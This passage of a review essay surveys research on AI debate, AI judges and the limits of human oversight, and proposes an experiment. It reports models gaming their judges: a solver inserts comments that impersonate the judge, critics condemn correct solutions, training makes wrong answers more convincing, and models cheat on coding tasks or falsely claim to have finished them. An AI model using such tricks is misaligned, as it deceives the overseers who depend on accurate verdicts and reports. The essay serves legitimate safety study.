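Debaters and consultants developed different habits in training. Fully trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as they had at the start. Trained consultants quoted about 70% fewer, though that change was barely statistically significant, and nearly everything they quoted in their second speech had already appeared in their first. Debaters who did well with the trained judge also did well when GPT-4o judged them (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants, the correlation was only 0.51, so they may have learned to exploit quirks of the trained judge.

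Arnesen and colleagues assigned each debater a side, so the trained model still argued for the wrong answer half the time. Their study shows that verdicts can improve during training, but it does not show that the model became more likely to answer correctly when free to choose its answer.

### More correct answers from a less accurate judge

Wells and colleagues let the model choose its answer. One copy of Qwen3-30B, the proposer, solved a competition mathematics problem, and another copy, the critic, argued against the solution. A much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged the solution. The researchers compared this setup with training without a critic and with training on the answer key.

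The proposer became more accurate on new problems in every run. With the small judge, debate did better than training without a critic and worse than training on the answer key. But in the longer of two debate formats, the judge became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution harshly. Sometimes it said at first that a solution appeared correct, then attacked it in the last speech, when the proposer could no longer reply.

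Accuracy could still rise because the training software compared eight attempts at each problem and rewarded those that scored above the group's average. Suppose the critic's attacks lead the judge to accept only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. The judge would reject most correct solutions, but they would still score higher on average than wrong ones. The comparison largely cancels out harshness towards every solution, so a judge can make many mistakes and still provide a useful training signal. The model would learn nothing about correctness if the judge accepted right and wrong solutions equally often.

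Wells and colleagues call their results "signs-of-life". They ran each condition with a single random seed and worked harder on the instructions for debate than on those for training without a critic. When the judge was as capable as the debaters, all the methods performed about equally well.

### Debate and reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising a reward by exploiting its errors instead of doing the intended task. Judge hacking is one form of it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a critic prevents reward hacking in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

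The Google DeepMind team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on difficult mathematics problems. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed throughout training and judged each solution eight times. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour. In debate, the model also played a critic, which wrote a short attack on the solution and received the remaining share as its reward. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure results, except in a comparison run that trained on them directly.

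Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained these comments, and by 60%, almost all did. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

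MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong solutions the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right solutions it rejects. An MCC of 1 means perfect judgment, and 0 means the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 65 of them and 10 of the wrong ones. The MCC is then 0.63. If the solver makes its solutions more convincing, the judge might accept 68 right ones and 25 wrong ones. The number accepted rises from 75 to 93, but the MCC falls to 0.25.

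With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer and the solver's accuracy did not fall after its peak. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with the answer key, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

The two-point gain is less certain than the improvement in stability. It comes from three runs without a critic and four with one, and the statistical test treated several attempts at the same problem as independent. The researchers acknowledge that this makes the test overconfident. They consider the improved stability more important in practice, because developers without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

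Debate alone did not prevent judge hacking. In early experiments without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think a debater will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the debater. They limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which also left the critic less room to explain subtle mistakes. Even with this limit, the critic learned to find fault with correct solutions, despite instructions to confirm them.

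The team also tried showing the judge two solutions and asking it to pick the better one, as in preference labeling. In this preliminary experiment, the solver learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time.

In another test, they told the solver to give wrong answers, but after training it was about as accurate as without that instruction. This is encouraging but mild evidence about behaviour, since a model that had learned to deceive might be harder to correct than one that had only been told to give wrong answers. All the accuracy figures count correct final answers, so they do not measure whether debate makes a model more honest in other situations.

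It is unclear how much the critic needs to learn. Gould and colleagues found no significant gain from optimising it, but Kenton and colleagues found that critics not trained alongside the solver were no better than no critic. Guan and Hou's training study, *When Debate Fails*, tested a prover-estimator game on long texts and reported that the incentives went wrong even though the researchers had matched the rewards to the theory.

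### Convincing answers that are still wrong

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) shows how far approval of a model's answers can diverge from their accuracy. Qwen3-4B, a small model, answered school mathematics questions and judged its own answers without an answer key. Zhou then trained it to favour the kind of answer it had accepted over the kind it had rejected. Zhou stopped the model from reasoning before it answered, to keep its accuracy low.

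After training, the judge accepted 93.8% of the answers, up from 71.6%, while the share that were correct fell from 20.9% to 20.2%. In a control run that rewarded correct answers, the acceptance rate did not inflate and accuracy rose by about three percentage points.

Zhou also showed the answers to other models, which had played no part in the training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
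|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

The model's wrong answers had become more convincing to all of these judges, not just to the model itself. Even when three models from different companies had to agree, more than half of the wrong answers still got through. Training against all three at once made the problem worse, and the resulting answers also fooled a fourth model more often.

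A simple formula shows when the danger is greatest. If a is the model's accuracy, f the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and m the share of right answers it rejects, then:

approval − accuracy = (1 − a)f − am

The gap between a model's approval rate and its accuracy, a, can never exceed 1 − a. A model that is right 20% of the time can have an approval rate up to 80 percentage points above its accuracy. When Zhou let the model reason first, it was right 84% of the time, and the gap was about 9 points. The risk of a large gap is therefore greatest on questions that the model usually gets wrong.

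When the judge had to write down its own answer before using the model's, it accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when it was merely told to recompute the answer and check. There is similar evidence that people rely less on an AI system if they answer first. But answering first only works if the judge can solve the problem. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the mathematics questions, whereas in a similar test on programming, answering first made the smallest judge slightly worse. This limits the method's use in debate, which is meant for questions that the judge cannot answer alone.

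Zhou's result does not occur in every run. When Gemma 3 12B played both roles, approval inflated in three of five runs. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) studied tasks whose outputs cannot be checked automatically. Models trained with judges that reason before deciding did well under a separate "gold-standard" judge, but partly by learning to produce outputs that fool AI judges in general. These outputs also did well on a widely used benchmark. Agreement between AI judges is therefore weak evidence that a model has improved.

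### What AI judges leave unknown about people

The judge in each of these training runs was an AI model, and some of the tricks that worked on it would probably fail with people. A person is unlikely to accept a solution because it contains the sentence "The judge is convinced", and might become suspicious after seeing the same trick several times. A judge model that isn't updated during training can keep accepting the same trick indefinitely.

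Other tricks could work on people too. Raters overlook many errors in confident answers, and long messages full of claims persuade people even when some are false. In Wen and colleagues' 2024 experiment, people approved more of a model's wrong outputs after it was trained on flawed human approval, but the experiment did not test whether a critic would have prevented this.

In practice a model would imitate people's verdicts, so a system in training could exploit the model's errors as well as people's. Arnesen and colleagues used such a model as their judge but did not check its verdicts on the new debates against people's verdicts. Kenton and colleagues caution that their judge and solver had similar designs and training data, so people overseeing a far more capable AI system might fail in different ways.

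### Do human answers still matter?

One objection to the 2019 argument is that developers now get much of their training signal from automatic checks and AI judges. In Kenton and colleagues' study, and in Wells and colleagues' runs with a weak judge, training with the answer key produced a more accurate model than training with any judge. When a program can check an answer, developers do not need a person to judge it. For other tasks, an AI judge is faster and cheaper than a person. Wells and colleagues suspect that AI companies will want to use their most capable models as judges, since their researchers seem to consider recent models at least as well aligned as older ones.

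In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris and colleagues reply that training still depends on people at every stage. The paper identifies five bottlenecks in human supervision:

- Human judgment is biased and depends on context.
- People hold different values and dispute them.
- People have limited attention and can review only so much.
- People are limited in reasoning about what would have happened otherwise.
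- People can verify only what their expertise lets them understand.

AI judges can relieve some of these bottlenecks, most obviously the limit on how much people can review. They cannot settle disputes about values, because someone still has to decide which values the judge should apply. People also have to check whether a judge is reliable. Before using GPT-4 Turbo as a judge, Arnesen and colleagues had to use human verdicts to correct its overconfidence and its tendency to agree with consultants.

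Automatic checks also contain human judgments, because people decide what each test should measure. When Elasky and colleagues ran debates on a set of programming problems, the transcripts showed that some tests did not match the written tasks. A model trained on those tests could learn to pass them without doing the task as written.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that the move towards AI feedback is a loss because human feedback becomes less able to correct mistakes. It also argues that users' ratings may be a poor substitute for oversight, since users prefer fluent and agreeable outputs even when those outputs make them less sceptical.

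The objection is strongest against collecting large numbers of ordinary labels. Irving and Askell thought aligning a very capable system might take thousands of people, but AI judges could do much of that work. The objection is weaker against improving the human answers that developers use to train and test those judges, since one mistake there can affect many verdicts. Still, evidence that people take part at every stage does not show how much a model would improve if they judged better. Wells and colleagues remain uncertain how far people should be involved in judging.

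### Work that people cannot reliably check

Irving and Buhl co-wrote both *AI alignment is a human problem* and *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. The second paper describes a case in which human approval could be seriously misleading. Developers hope to use AI systems to research how to align later systems. Some of this work, such as writing code for an experiment, has clear standards of success. But there is no clear standard for judging what the experiment implies about a more capable system, and people may be systematically wrong about such questions. If they are, training AI systems on human approval would teach those systems to produce convincing mistakes.

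One difficult judgment is how to combine evidence. Suppose ten tests each have a 30% chance of missing a dangerous model. If their failures are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 6 in a million. But if there is a 5% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption, one that would let a dangerous model pass every test, the chance that all ten miss it is at least 5%. A reviewer could find each result sound and still badly underestimate the overall risk.

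According to the paper, such mistakes are likely to be harder to find in AI research than in human research. AI systems may make unfamiliar kinds of errors, produce more studies than reviewers can compare, or use arguments that people cannot follow. Copies of the same model may also repeat the same mistake. Science usually corrects errors over time, as when experiments led physicists to give up the idea that light travels through an invisible "aether". But developers may not get the chance to correct a mistaken safety assessment if it leads them to release a dangerous system.

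The paper cites evidence that models already misreport their work. In tests, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29% of samples that it had finished. Researchers caught these failures, and the paper says many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. Its main claim is a prediction about harder work, not a measurement of how often reviewers approve flawed research.

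If the prediction is right, collecting more approval from the same reviewers will not help. Developers would have to improve the reviewers' answers or rely on generalisation from easier tasks. Measuring answer quality could still show which kinds of work reviewers cannot judge reliably.

### An experiment that would test the link

To test whether better human answers produce better-behaved models, researchers would have to vary the quality of the answers and compare the models trained on them. One design would be:

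1. Choose tasks with known answers that the raters and the training process never see, such as programs with hidden tests.
2. Randomly assign raters to different procedures, such as judging alone, with checkable evidence or after a debate.
3. Train a separate judge model on each group's answers, then train several copies of the same starting model against each judge.
4. Have the raters judge new outputs during training, and update the judge models.
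5. Compare the trained models on accuracy, on how often their wrong answers fool people, and on kinds of task that nobody labelled.

The researchers could also add random errors to the more accurate group's labels until both groups' labels were equally accurate. If models trained on the two sets still behaved differently, the kind of mistake would matter as well as the number.

If Irving and Askell are right, judgments from the raters who remain most accurate on the trained models' outputs should produce the best-behaved models. If the models behave equally well whatever the raters' accuracy, something else is limiting the models' behavior, such as the learning method or the models' existing ability.

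The experiment looks affordable for small models. Wells and colleagues estimate that 100 training steps with their 30-billion-parameter model cost about $250. Those steps involve 51,200 debates, which would take people more than 8,500 hours to judge at ten minutes each. But people could judge a sample of 1,000 in about 170 hours, and their judgments could be used to train a model to judge the rest. Researchers would need many training runs, because testing one trained model on thousands of questions does not show how much results vary between runs.

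Researchers have tried parts of this design but apparently not the whole. Wen and colleagues measured how training affected human evaluators, but did not compare models trained on better and worse human answers. Wu and Horter and colleagues altered or generated labels artificially. Arnesen and colleagues trained their judge on human verdicts but did not vary the verdicts' quality.

Kenton and colleagues weakened an AI judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. The solver then learned to exploit the judge faster. When the solver could reply to the critic, its accuracy rose almost to the level it reached with the normal judge and no reply. This is some of the best evidence that a model's behaviour depends on both the judge's ability and the help the judge receives, but nobody appears to have run the same comparison with human judges.
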